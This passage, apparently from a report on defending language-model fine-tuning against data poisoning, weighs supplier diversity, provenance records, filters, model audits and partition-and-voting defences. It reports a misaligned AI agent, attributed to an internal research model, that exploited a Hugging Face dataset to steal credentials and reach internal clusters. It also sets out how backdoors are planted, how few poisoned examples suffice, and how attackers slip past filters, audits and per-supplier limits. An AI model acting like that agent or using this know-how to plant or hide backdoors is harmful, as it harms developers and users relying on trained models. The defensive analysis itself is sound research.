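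| Llama 70B | Small | 64% | 40% |
| Llama 70B | Medium | 22% | 29% |
| Llama 70B | Large | 30% | 51% |

Before fine-tuning, the rates were 38% for the 8B model and 14% for the 70B model, so every dataset made them less safe. Using four sources was safer than using one when small models wrote the answers, but more dangerous when medium or large models did. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that answers from several large models might reinforce conflicting safety behaviors, but they didn't test this. Human-written answers weren't safe either, with rates of 54% and 48%.

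The third test measured self-preference, the tendency of a model to prefer its own writing when it acts as a judge. For the 8B model, the score fell from 0.26 before fine-tuning to 0.19 with one source, 0.16 with four and about zero with human answers. However, this bias was clear only when the model chose between two texts, since it showed little self-preference even before fine-tuning when it rated texts separately.

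All three results are hard to interpret because the sole writer in every single-source dataset was a Llama model, from the same family as the model being fine-tuned. The comparison changed both the number of writers and how closely they were related to that model. A dataset written entirely by Qwen might have preserved as much variety as the one written by four models. The experiment also had no attacker, so it didn't test whether using several sources would make deliberate poisoning harder.

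### When a second source adds a false cue

Adding a source can also make a model less reliable, even if all the data is good. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models to detect diseases in chest X-rays, using data from four hospital collections. They compared models trained on one collection with models trained on two, and tested them all on images from both collections. They divided the test images into four groups, by hospital and by whether the patient had the disease, and recorded the accuracy for the worst group. In 47 of 108 comparisons, adding the second collection lowered this accuracy, even though some of the test images came from the same hospital as the added data.

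The cause seems to be that hospitals differ in how common a disease is and in how their images look. Pneumonia appeared in 6.82% of images in one collection and 1.31% in another. Recognising the hospital doesn't help a model predict pneumonia within either collection, but it does in the combined data, where an image from the first is about five times as likely to show the disease. Given a patch of only 8 by 8 pixels, a model could tell which of two pairs of collections an image came from with 99.6% accuracy.

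In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for patients this shortcut would classify correctly and fell for those it would misclassify, which is strong evidence that the models used it. The extra images helped in other ways. When the researchers kept the total number of images fixed, adding the second hospital hurt performance in 51% of comparisons.

Compton and colleagues then removed some images so that the disease was equally common in both collections. In 45 of the 47 cases where adding the second hospital's images had done harm, this balancing gave better results than simply combining the collections, but only 33 of those 45 also did better than using images from a single hospital. Of the 61 cases where the second hospital's images had helped, balancing made results worse in 26, probably because it discarded useful images.

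Language models can pick up similar cues from their suppliers' data, as Tülu 3 did from its coding and mathematics datasets. Unlike the hospitals, a malicious supplier could choose both the style of its examples and how often they contained a particular kind of answer.

### When added sources break a false association

More sources help when their contents overlap in the right way. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied this in robots that follow written instructions. They fine-tuned a model on demonstrations with two objects, each filmed from a different camera position. When they asked for the second object but used the first camera position, the robot often went for the first object. It succeeded 20% of the time in such tests. After they added demonstrations with a third object filmed from both positions, it succeeded 75% of the time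 and no longer relied on the camera position.

They also worked out how strongly two features become linked when a developer combines two datasets of equal size. Their measure runs from 0, when one feature reveals nothing about the other, to 1, when each completely determines the other. If the datasets share no values of either feature, the link is

I = 4 / (C + 4)

Here C is the total variety of both features within the two datasets, in bits. A feature with only one value contributes 0 bits, a feature with two equally common values contributes 1, and one with four equally common values contributes 2.

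Suppose one of the phone company's contractors writes only about billing and always begins with "Good day", while another writes only about faults and always begins with "Hello". C is 0, so I is 1, and you can always tell the subject from the greeting. Now suppose each contractor covers two subjects and uses two greetings, in every combination, and the contractors have no subjects or greetings in common. C is then 4 and I is 0.5. With four of each, I is still 0.33, so variety within each source weakens the link only gradually. If both contractors use the same subjects and greetings equally often, the link disappears.

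The formula assumes that the two features are unrelated within each source. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own position, one model's success rate on new combinations of task and position fell to zero. The added variety made the problem worse because each new position identified a task.

The bank can apply the same reasoning to its 500 examples. The table compares three ways to add 500 more.

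| Added examples | Refusals outside Northmoor | Approvals in Northmoor | Effect on the Northmoor rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same branch again | 0 | 0 | Still fits all the data |
| A branch elsewhere that supplies only approvals | 0 | 0 | Still fits all the data |
| A branch that serves every region | 50 | 80 | 130 examples contradict it |

Only the third option provides evidence against the false rule, but some of the bias could remain. If that branch also refused 10 customers in Northmoor, the combined data would contain refusals for 70 of 150 people there (47%), compared with 50 of 850 elsewhere (6%). The bank could reduce the difference by asking for more examples of approvals from Northmoor.

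It should also compare how often the branches refuse. In this example, each refuses 60 of 500 customers, so knowing the branch from its writing style doesn't help predict the answer. If the new branch had refused 250, its style would have become a false cue, as the look of a hospital's X-rays did.

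## Is each added source a safeguard or another way in?

The bank's new branch helped because its examples contradicted a false rule. But a new branch also has its own staff, computers and suppliers, and someone could tamper with the data through any of them. Whether a new source adds more protection than risk depends mostly on how much data each source supplies and whether one attacker can reach several sources.

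### How the odds change with more suppliers

Suppose the phone company buys 10,000 examples in equal portions from k independent suppliers. Each supplier has a 2% chance of being bad, in which case all its examples are poisoned. A backdoor needs 250 poisoned examples to work.

With k suppliers, the chance that at least one is bad is 1 − 0.98^k, which rises from 2% with one supplier to 18% with 10 and 87% with 100. The expected number of poisoned examples stays at 200, because each supplier provides a smaller portion as k grows (k × 0.02 × 10,000/k = 200). If harm grew in proportion to the number of poisoned examples, the number of suppliers would make no difference on average. Harm from a backdoor doesn't grow this way, because a backdoor needs a minimum number of poisoned examples to work.

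| Suppliers | Examples from each | At least one is bad | Backdoor works if bad suppliers act separately | Backdoor works if they share a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 40 | 250 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 50 | 200 | 64% | 0% | 26% |
| 100 | 100 | 87% | 0% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 10 | almost 100% | 0% | 15% |

Going from one supplier to 10 makes a working backdoor about nine times as likely, because each of the 10 still sends far more than the 250 examples a backdoor needs. The risk is highest with 40 suppliers, when each can send just enough examples to plant a backdoor alone. With more than 40, attackers who act separately all fail.

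Poisoned examples from different suppliers add up if they share a trigger, perhaps because one person bribed all the bad suppliers. With 100 suppliers, three bad ones are enough to reach 250 poisoned examples, and the chance of having at least three is 32.3%. With 1,000 suppliers, the number of poisoned examples usually stays close to its average of 200, so it is less likely to reach 250.

All of these inputs are assumptions. Nobody has measured how often data suppliers turn malicious, so the 2% is an illustration. The 250 comes from the pre-training tests by Souly and colleagues, who needed only 50 to 90 poisoned examples in one of their fine-tuning tests. If 90 were enough here, any one of 100 suppliers could plant a backdoor alone, and an attack's chance of success would be 87%. With 1,000 suppliers and a shared trigger, it would be over 99%, because the average of 200 poisoned examples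 would be well above the 90 needed.

An attacker may need even fewer than 90 poisoned examples. In *PoisonForge*, Sun and colleagues used 10 among 1,000, and the attack success rate passed 70% in 11 of 12 models in the most vulnerable setting. They didn't test whether 10 would still be enough among 10,000. But an attacker will often control only part of a supplier's work, such as one employee's share, which makes the table too pessimistic.

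### Limiting what each supplier can contribute

Based on the table, one possible safeguard is to accept fewer examples from each supplier than an attack needs. A fixed number of examples is a safer limit than a percentage. A limit of 2.49% allows 249 examples in a dataset of 10,000 but 2,490 in a dataset of 100,000, even though the larger dataset may give very little extra protection.

If suppliers might work together, the limit on each must be lower. To protect itself against any two of them, the phone company could accept at most 124 examples from each, so it would need at least 81 suppliers. Such limits are hardest for small businesses to meet. If 50 poisoned examples were enough to compromise a dataset of 1,000, a limit of 49 per supplier would require 21 suppliers, and few companies would hire 21 people to write 1,000 questions.

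Restricting each supplier to a few subjects might also help. When Wan and colleagues poisoned the data for only two tasks, the poison had little effect on new tasks. But the restriction would tie each supplier's style to particular subjects, which is how the false cues in the hospital and robot experiments arose.

### When many suppliers are really one

The limit fails if one attacker can pose as several suppliers. With 100 suppliers, an attacker who opens three accounts on a freelance platform can send 300 examples without breaking any rule. The risk then depends on how hard it is to open an account and win work. The phone company would have to check who controls each account, for example by verifying identities and looking for shared payment details.

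Honest suppliers can also fail together. Suppose all 100 work through one annotation platform, and an attacker can reach them only by breaching it. If the chance of a breach is 2%, the chance of having at least one bad supplier falls from 87% to 2%. But a breach would compromise all 100 at once, so the company has the same risk as with one supplier.

Public datasets can share material that their makers did not knowingly choose. Li and colleagues found this when they mapped the origins of such datasets in *Tracing the Roots*. Two training datasets contained many questions from Omni-Math, a set of competition questions used to test models. The makers of a third, Caco-1.3M, drew on both and so included 37.95% of Omni-Math, although they had not added it directly. Poisoned examples could spread the same way. Mathematics datasets seem especially exposed, because they had an average of 2.92 generations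 of source datasets behind them, compared with 1.05 for general datasets.

Copies can get around a limit too. If three suppliers each copy the same 100 poisoned examples from a public file, the dataset contains 300. Removing exact duplicates brings this back to 100, but reworded copies would remain.

A single model can even link datasets that have no examples in common. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and had it write short answers to the 52,000 requests in Alpaca. They then removed every answer in which a keyword search or another language model detected the target. Training on the remaining answers still made models much more likely to name the target when asked for a favourite.

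Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work that found hidden traits pass only between models with the same starting point. In their own tests, however, Google's Gemma 3 wrote the answers, and the preference for Reagan spread to models from other companies. In tests with 20,000 examples, Llama-3.1-8B named him 74% of the time and Qwen3-14B 96%, compared with 0% after clean training. The effect is hard to predict, since a newer Gemma model named him only 6% of the time.

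This attack's success depended on the proportion of poisoned answers rather than their number. It worked about as well with 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 as with 4,000 among 10,000. Clean data from other suppliers should therefore weaken it, and a percentage limit on each supplier's data would make sense. Most of the tests assumed that the compromised model had written the entire dataset. This is unusual, though the makers of LLM-jp-4 came fairly close to relying on one model this way.

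### How attackers get in

Attackers may not need to deal with a developer's suppliers. They can instead use the expired-domain attack described earlier, which can cost as little as $60. The NSA and its partners call it split-view poisoning, because a dataset's makers and its later users see different content at the same address.

For an attacker, timing can matter more than money. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages twice a month, at known times. An attacker can edit a page just before it is copied, and the published copy keeps the false version even if an editor corrects the page soon afterward. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. They suggest copying the pages in random order, or holding back new edits until somebody has reviewed them.

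Both methods target large web collections. They would affect fine-tuning mainly when developers turn web pages into questions and answers, and the rewriting might remove some of the poison.

Confirmed attacks on fine-tuning datasets are much harder to find. The best-documented recent incident involved a malicious dataset but wasn't data poisoning. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the dataset exploited two weaknesses in the platform's processing system to run code on one of its machines. The intruder, an autonomous AI agent system, then stole login credentials and reached several internal clusters over a weekend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion mainly to one of the company's internal research models.

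Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had altered any public dataset. But someone with the right access to the platform could change datasets from many unrelated publishers at once. A developer who combined 20 of those datasets might treat them as 20 independent sources, even though they share a host.

A less reliable account, Vechron's *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset*, describes poison in a public fine-tuning dataset. The author claims to have uploaded 1,050 code examples, 50 of them poisoned, in October 2025, with a description copied from a popular dataset. By the author's count, the dataset was downloaded 2,400 times in six months. Hugging Face then reportedly removed it within 48 hours of the author's report but had no way to notify the people who had downloaded it. Nobody seems to have confirmed the account, and downloads don't show how many people trained a model on the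 data.

Lakera, a company that sells AI security products, lists several other incidents from 2025. In one, a model reportedly learned a backdoor from comments in public code. In another, a single phrase removed the safety limits of xAI's Grok 4, and Lakera suggests social media posts in the training data were the likely cause. Neither account identifies an attacker who poisoned a fine-tuning dataset and harmed a model's users.

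There seems to be no well-documented case of that kind from 2025 or 2026. Such attacks may be rare, or developers may rarely notice or disclose them. There are too few documented cases to replace the assumed 2% with a measured figure.

### Hashes, signatures and provenance records

Hashes, a type of checksum, can guard against some forms of tampering. If a dataset's makers publish a hash for every item they have checked, later users can recalculate it and discard any item that doesn't match. This would stop an attacker who had bought an expired domain, though users would also lose pages whose owners had made harmless changes. The NSA and its partners recommend these checks for lists of links, but note that data collected by crawling the web has no trusted original to compare with.

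A digital signature also identifies the signer. The supplier signs the hash with a secret key, and the developer checks the signature with a matching public key. The agencies advise suppliers to sign the original data, and anyone who revises it to sign the new version. If the database that stores the data fails its certificate check before a training run, they advise the developer to stop the run and look for alterations.

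Even an honest supplier can sign data that was already bad. If an attacker edits Wikipedia just before a copy is made, the hash of that copy will match the false version, and a corrected version will fail the check. If the model that writes a supplier's answers is compromised, the supplier can still honestly sign every answer. The agencies similarly note that content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits, can't establish on their own that the content is true.

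Provenance records still matter, because without them the phone company can't limit each supplier's contribution. For AI-written answers, the record should also name the model that wrote them. Automatic tracing can fill some gaps, but Li and colleagues warn that their method can't recover links that dataset makers leave out or hide, as an attacker would have good reason to do.

### The case for a few verified suppliers

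Good vetting can make a small number of suppliers safer than they appear in the table. Suppose vetting lowers each supplier's chance of being bad from 2% to 0.5%, but the phone company can afford to vet only four. The chance that at least one is bad is then 1 − 0.995⁴, or about 2%. With 100 unvetted suppliers, a backdoor would have a 32% chance of working if the bad ones shared a trigger, and no chance if they acted separately.

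The better choice therefore depends on which attacker the company is worried about and whether an attack needs 250 examples. If it needs only 90, the four vetted suppliers are clearly safer, because any one of the 100 could succeed alone.

Using fewer suppliers is less of an advantage if the developer reads the data. The amount of reading needed to find poison depends on how many examples are poisoned and hardly at all on how many people wrote them. If 250 of the 10,000 examples are visibly poisoned, somebody who reads 120 at random has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. With 50 poisoned examples, the same chance requires reading about 600. This is little enough work that any developer should do it, but it works only if the reader recognises the poison. The number lists used by Clarke and colleagues would probably go unnoticed, as would most of the short answers in *Phantom Transfer*.

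A small set of verified examples can also help repair a poisoned model, though this seems to depend heavily on the method. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) poisoned 20% of Alpaca so that a trigger made models insult the user. On Llama 2 7B, four kinds of trigger had attack success rates between 84% and 96%. Kim and Lee then fine-tuned the model again on 128 clean examples, few enough for a person to check. This nearly removed one backdoor, but the other three still worked at least 80% of the time.

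Their own method reduced all four rates to below 1% with the same 128 examples. The developer adds a few harmless backdoors during the original training, then uses the clean examples to teach the model to ignore those known triggers. This apparently also disrupts the attacker's backdoor. But after the treatment, another model, Qwen3-8B, followed between 77% and 81% of ordinary instructions correctly, compared with 90% for a version trained only on clean data.

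Kim and Lee's method doesn't depend on knowing the trigger or the behaviour, unlike the targeted examples that Souly and colleagues used against their German backdoor. But it may not work against very different attacks. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li and colleagues tested defences against attacks on other stages of fine-tuning and found that the defences rarely worked.

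### Searching for poisoned examples

Filters can be very good at catching poison that looks unusual. Draganov and colleagues tested two filters on an existing attack that used an invented word as its trigger. One looked for unusual word frequencies, and the other had a language model review the examples. Both caught every poisoned example.

The same types of filter caught less than 6% of the poisoned answers in *Phantom Transfer*, even when the reviewing model knew the target and how the attack worked. The basic versions also removed about 4% and 8% of a clean dataset, so their choices were little better than random. After the best-informed review, GPT-4.1 still named the UK as its favourite in 56% of tests, compared with 50% after the researchers deleted a random tenth of the data.

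Having another model reword every answer gave mixed results. For GPT-4.1 mini, it reduced the rate for Reagan from 78% to 24%, but the rate for the UK was higher with rewording (52%) than with random deletion (36%). Developers who pass suppliers' data through a trusted model would therefore get some protection against some hidden preferences, but couldn't easily tell which ones. The researchers didn't formally test whether people could find patterns that the filters missed.

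### Auditing the finished model

If the examples look clean, a developer can still check the trained model's behaviour for signs of poisoning. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, October 2026) describes such an audit, for use when the auditor doesn't know what the planted content is or which kind of task triggers it. It targets attacks like those in *PoisonForge*, where the trigger is a kind of task, such as writing poems.

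The auditor needs access to the model before and after fine-tuning, and a list of tasks to check. In the experiments, this list had 141 tasks. For each one, both models read the same text and predict the next word at many points. The audit measures how much their predictions differ:

D(p, q) = ½ · KL(p ‖ m) + ½ · KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2

Here p and q are the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next word, and m is their average. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. D is 0 when the models agree exactly and increases as their predictions differ more.

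The audit keeps the three tasks with the highest average difference and collects 90 answers to each from both models. It reports poisoning if a word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers but in none of the original model's. This longer check is necessary because fine-tuning on clean data also changes a model's predictions.

The researchers tested the audit on 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The audit identified the right task in 56 of them. It did much better when the attack worked well, identifying the right task in 45 of the 53 models with an attack success rate of at least 60%. It raised a false alarm for one of 30 clean models.

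These results depended heavily on the clean training data. The original models had trained on 20 clean tasks. The researchers retrained 12 of the poisoned models with different clean data and the same 30 poisoned examples:

| Clean training data | Models for which the audit named the right task |
|---|---|
| 20 tasks | 8 of 12 |
| 40 or 100 tasks | At most 2 of 12 |
| 1,000 general chat examples | 8 of 12 |

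The added tasks were also on the auditor's list. Training on them changed the model's predictions for those tasks, so they were among the three that the audit examined more closely, and the poisoned task usually was not. Most of the attacks still worked, and the audit detected every successful one when the researchers specified which task to examine. More variety had therefore hidden the poison from the audit without making it harmless, a drawback missing from the usual advice to diversify.

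Fixing this problem takes fairly little compute. Examining the top 10 tasks instead of the top three restored the result to 8 of 12 for both 40 and 100 tasks, and generating the answers took 3.3 times as much compute. But in the main experiment, examining 10 tasks also produced false alarms for three of eight clean models, while examining three produced none.

A larger gap is that the auditor must think to put the poisoned task on the list of tasks to check. When the researchers removed it, the audit passed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. An attack that alternated between five names for the same thing also went undetected, because no single name appeared often enough.

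An audit designed for one type of attack can miss another entirely. Sun and colleagues also tested a scanner that tries to reconstruct trigger words. It identified two of four models with such triggers and none of 18 models with poisoned tasks. In *Phantom Transfer*, asking models directly about their preferences raised suspicion in every test of a model with a constant hidden preference, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. This questioning did substantially worse when the preference appeared only with a trigger.

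### Retraining without one source

Once someone notices a fault, the developer can look for its origin by retraining the model, leaving out a different source each time. If the phone company's model stops answering Michael in German after retraining without the seventh supplier's examples, those examples are the likely cause. Murray and colleagues did something similar when they removed one dataset from Tülu 3's training.

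This requires one new training run for each supplier. Results can vary between runs, so a developer might do each run three times, which makes 30 runs for 10 suppliers and 300 for 100. That may be affordable for a small model and a few thousand examples, but not for a large developer with millions of examples. Testing each supplier's data alone would use less data per run, but it could miss poison that has an effect only in a mixture.

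Repeatedly splitting the suppliers in half is faster if a single supplier caused the fault. The developer trains on each half, keeps the half that reproduces the fault and splits it again, so 100 suppliers take about seven rounds. The method works badly when several suppliers share a trigger. Suppose three of the 100 are bad, with 100 poisoned examples each, and the backdoor still needs 250. A random split puts all three in the same half only 24% of the time. Otherwise, neither half has enough poisoned examples to create the backdoor, so both look clean.

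Leaving out one supplier at a time would identify all three bad suppliers in this case, because removing any one leaves only 200 poisoned examples. With four bad suppliers, removing one leaves 300, so the backdoor survives every test and none of the four looks responsible. An honest supplier can also look responsible if its clean examples provided the contrast that made a backdoor appear.

The developer also needs to know what fault to test for. If nobody knows, comparing models might provide a clue. *Localize-and-Detect* compared changes in the models' internal activity with those in clean fine-tuned models, and this ranked the poisoned task among the top three for all 108 models. Comparing them with only the original model did so for at most 29. A developer could use a version retrained without the bad supplier's data as the clean model, but would have to guess which version that was. The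 best of these comparisons also ranked a task first after entirely clean training on it, so it can show where a model changed but not whether an attacker was responsible.

If the developer finds the bad supplier, a version of the model trained without that supplier's data already exists. That version is safe only if the provenance records are good enough for the developer to find any poisoned examples that other suppliers copied.

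## Training methods that compare sources instead of pooling them

A developer with good provenance records can also compare the sources with one another during training, before relying on any of them. In theory, this is much better than pooling. An attacker who controls a fixed share of a pooled dataset can keep a model's error above a certain level however much data there is, whereas a method that compares sources can approach the lowest possible error with enough data, if fewer than half of the sources are corrupt. However, fine-tuning data often violates the theory's assumptions, and few researchers have tested these methods on fine-tuned language models.

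### Why pooled data has a limit

Two classic results describe how much damage an attacker can do to a single dataset. In a 1993 result by Kearns and Li, the attacker can change each example with probability α, and no training method can get the error below α/(1 − α). In a 2002 result by Bshouty and colleagues, the attacker sees the whole dataset before choosing which share α to change, and no method has more than a 50% chance of an error below 2α. If α is 10%, these limits are 11% and 20%. More data doesn't help, because the attacker's part grows with the rest. (In the dilution experiments, the number of poisoned examples stayed fixed.)

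A weaker attacker, who can change only certain suppliers' work, still causes this problem if the developer pools the data. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) proves this with an argument that fits the phone company well. Suppose ten contractors each write 1,000 examples and one of them is malicious. One customer in 18 asks whether a certain plan covers calls from abroad, and the correct answer is yes. The nine honest contractors together supply about 500 examples of this question, all answered "yes". The malicious contractor supplies another 500, all answered "no".

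The pooled dataset then has 500 of each answer. If the correct answer had been "no", the attacker would have written 500 examples with "yes", and the pooled dataset would have looked exactly the same. No training method can tell these two situations apart, however robust it is, so it can only guess. In the general version of the proof, there is always some task for which

P(error > α / (8(1 − α))) > 1/20

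For α = 10%, this formula gives an error of 1.4%, which is well below the classic limits but doesn't shrink with more data. A developer who had kept the contractors' work separate would have seen nine contractors answer "yes" and one answer "no".

### How the comparison works

Konstantinov and colleagues assume N sources with m examples each. The attacker controls fewer than half of the sources, can change everything in them, and knows both the honest data and the training method. The developer doesn't know which sources are corrupt, or how many. Their method has three steps:

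1. Measure the distance between every two sources. For every rule h that the model could learn, compare its error on source i with its error on source j. The distance is the largest difference, d(i, j) = max |error_i(h) − error_j(h)|.
2. Trust a source if it is within a set distance of at least half of the others.
3. Pool the trusted sources and train on them in the usual way.

Honest sources are close to one another if they sample the same population, and they are in the majority, so they all pass. A corrupt source can pass only if it is close to at least one honest source. Every rule then does about as well on the corrupt data as on honest data, so including it does little harm.

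The proof limits how much worse the trained model can be than the best available rule. With k honest sources, and with high probability,

extra error ≤ 2·s(km) + 6α·s(m)

Here α is the share of sources that are corrupt, and s(n) is the largest likely gap between a rule's error on n honest examples and its true error. In many settings s(n) shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the extra error is roughly proportional to 1/√(km) + α/√m. The first term is the extra error a developer would expect from training on all the honest data, and the second arises because the developer doesn't know which data is honest. Both terms approach zero as each source supplies more examples.

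The table applies this to 10,000 examples when 10% of the sources are corrupt. The figures leave out constants, so they are useful only for comparison with one another.

| Sources | Examples from each | 1/√(km) | α/√m | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.021 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.042 |

One honest supplier with 1,000 examples would score 0.032, so ten suppliers are better than one even when one of them is malicious. Konstantinov and colleagues see this as a reason for honest parties to share data. But splitting the same amount of data among more suppliers makes the result worse, because ten examples from each are too few to judge a supplier by. This is in tension with the advice to accept only a little data from each supplier.

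No method can avoid this problem entirely. Konstantinov and colleagues also proved that for some tasks, any method has at least a 1 in 20 chance of an error above α/(8m), where α is the share of sources that are corrupt and m is the number of examples in each source. The attacker picks a question so rare that only a few honest sources contain it, then copies those sources with the answer reversed. With 100 sources of 100 examples each, ten of them corrupt, a question that makes up one in 2,000 examples would appear in about five honest sources, and the attacker can easily produce five copies with the opposite answer. Adding sources doesn't help if the attacker controls the same share of the new ones, because the bound doesn't depend on the number of sources. It does help if the attacker controls a fixed number of sources, such as two, while the number of honest ones grows.

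A weaker version of the result also holds for an attacker who inspects all the data before choosing which sources to corrupt. In that version, the α in the second term is replaced by its fourth root, so 0.1 becomes 0.56, though Konstantinov and colleagues suspect that the fourth root comes from a weakness in their proof.

### What the theorem doesn't cover

The theorem assumes that honest sources all sample the same population, which is nearly the opposite of what people mean by varied sources. If one contractor writes about billing and another about faults, their data can differ greatly even though both are honest. The method might reject an honest specialist, or the developer might have to loosen the test so much that a malicious contractor passes too. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Qiao that when honest sources cover different inputs but agree on the right answers, a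 developer can still learn a good rule for each source but can't reliably learn a single rule for all of them. Contractors who each cover every subject would suit the theorem better and would also help break up false associations.

A backdoor can also barely change the average error. If one customer in 1,000 is called Michael and the model wrongly answers every Michael in German, its average error rises by 0.1 percentage points. A theorem about average error could therefore hold even if the backdoor worked every time. An attacker can also choose a trigger that never appears in honest data, so the honest sources contain no examples of the correct response to it.

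The distance test in the proof would probably miss such an attack. A contractor who poisoned 90 of 1,000 examples could change a rule's error on that source by at most 9 percentage points. With ten sources of 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, a standard version of s(n) gives a threshold of at least 23 points, before allowing for the model's complexity. A developer could choose a stricter threshold, but a large language model can memorise thousands of examples, so some version of it would do perfectly on one honest contractor's work and terribly on another's. The test would therefore measure a large distance even between honest sources.

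The theorem also does not account for the computation required, and nobody can check every rule that a language model might learn. It is better read as a proof that recording who supplied which data is valuable than as a method a developer could run.

### Weighting sources against a trusted dataset

A developer who has some trusted data doesn't need an honest majority. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, measure each source's distance d_i from a small trusted dataset and give closer sources more weight in training. The weights w_i add up to 1 and minimise

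Σ w_i·d_i + λ·√(Σ w_i²/m_i)

The first part penalises weight on sources that differ from the trusted data, and the second penalises relying on too few examples. If λ is very large, the method weights every example equally, as pooling does. If λ is zero, all the weight goes to the closest source, which is the trusted dataset itself if the developer includes it. The developer chooses λ by testing several values on the trusted data.

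Konstantinov and Lampert tested this on photographs of animals, with 500 trusted images and 59 outside sources of 500 images each. They trained models to recognise 85 attributes, such as whether the animal was black, and varied the number of damaged outside sources from none to all 59. They used six kinds of damage, such as shuffling the labels or blurring the pictures. With 85 attributes and six kinds of damage, they had 510 comparisons for most numbers of damaged sources.

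With 50 of the 59 sources damaged, weighting was clearly better than pooling in 468 comparisons and better than using only the trusted images in 442. It was never clearly worse than either. With all 59 damaged, it did as well as using the trusted images alone. Methods that took a median across separately trained models did reasonably well until about half of the sources were bad and then failed.

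The method also helped when honest sources differed. One test, on reviews of 957 products, involved predicting whether a review of one product was positive, given 100 trusted reviews of that product and 100 reviews of each of the others. The average error was 28.9% with weighting, 30.1% with only the trusted reviews and 31.2% with pooling. The gain is modest, but the test included differences between honest sources, which the later theorem does not cover.

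Neither test involved a backdoor. The models were simple, and the damage usually affected a whole source, so it was easy to measure. If a contractor poisoned only 2% of otherwise good work, the contractor's data would probably still be close enough to the trusted data to get nearly full weight.

### Partition and voting

The ensembles that official guidance recommends limit what a corrupt source can do, even if the developer doesn't know which source is corrupt. In partition and voting, the developer splits the data into groups, trains one model on each, and takes the majority answer. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) showed that this method gives a mathematical guarantee for each individual answer, rather than a bound on the average error.

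Suppose the phone company has 42 contractors and puts two in each of 21 groups. Asked whether a customer can return an opened phone, 14 models answer yes and 7 answer no. An attacker who controls three groups can switch at most three votes, which leaves 11 to 10, and yes still wins. With four groups, the result becomes 10 to 11. Leaving aside ties, the number of corrupt groups that an answer can withstand is

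r = ⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. The guarantee assumes the worst, namely that a single poisoned example gives the attacker full control of a model. It therefore doesn't matter how many examples a corrupt contractor writes, how well they are hidden or whether they use a trigger, as long as the models vote on the actual question, trigger included.

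Levine and Feizi assign each example to a group by a fixed calculation on its content, so their guarantee is stated as a number of poisoned examples. The phone company would need to group its data by contractor instead, because one contractor's examples could otherwise end up in every group. Even then, an attacker posing as eight contractors could place examples in eight groups.

Training the groups separately may also help against the effect Clarke and colleagues found, where clean examples from elsewhere make a hidden backdoor appear, because a model trained on only one supplier's work never sees the other suppliers' clean examples. Nobody seems to have tested this. A supplier could also cause the same effect by including clean examples of its own.

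### What the guarantee costs

The table shows some of Levine and Feizi's results for image classifiers. The last column gives the number of training images an attacker could add or remove with the method still guaranteeing a correct answer for half of the test images.

| Images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
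| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

The number of changes the guarantee covers can never exceed half the number of models, so training more models raises the limit. But each model then has less data and makes more mistakes, and their votes are more divided. For the photographs, 250 models gave a weaker guarantee and lower accuracy than 50. A guarantee against nine changes in a dataset of 50,000 is very little protection.

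If the attacker can change only the labels, the guarantees are much better, because every model can learn from all the images without their labels. With 1,000 models, the vote on the small photographs was 89.0% accurate and withstood 392 changed labels. The phone company could come closest to this by writing the customers' questions itself and buying only the answers, though the result might not carry over to text.

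Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried the method on a much larger task, with 1.28 million images in 1,000 categories. A single model's first guess was right 52.5% of the time, compared with 35.9% for a vote among three models and 18.3% for a vote among 16. Training time fell from 5.3 hours to 2.9 with 16 models because the researchers made each model smaller. Classifying the test images took six to eight times as long.

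Wang and Feizi also planted a backdoor at random throughout the data, so every model received some poisoned images. With 32 poisoned images in total, the attack success rate was 70% for a single model and 23% for a vote among 16 models. With 384, the rates were 98% and 97%. Each of the 16 models received about 2 poisoned images in the first case and 24 in the second, although the poisoning rate in each model's share of the data was the same as in the whole dataset. They conclude that a backdoor can fail in a smaller dataset even at the same poisoning rate, which agrees with the evidence from language models that the number of poisoned examples matters most.

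A much better guarantee of this kind may not be possible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a general limit on how much poison any method can withstand. If the conjecture is right, the partition-and-voting method comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided the models learn from as few examples as possible. This is encouraging for fine-tuning, because a model that has already learned a language may need only a hundred examples to learn a new task.

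### Voting with fine-tuned language models

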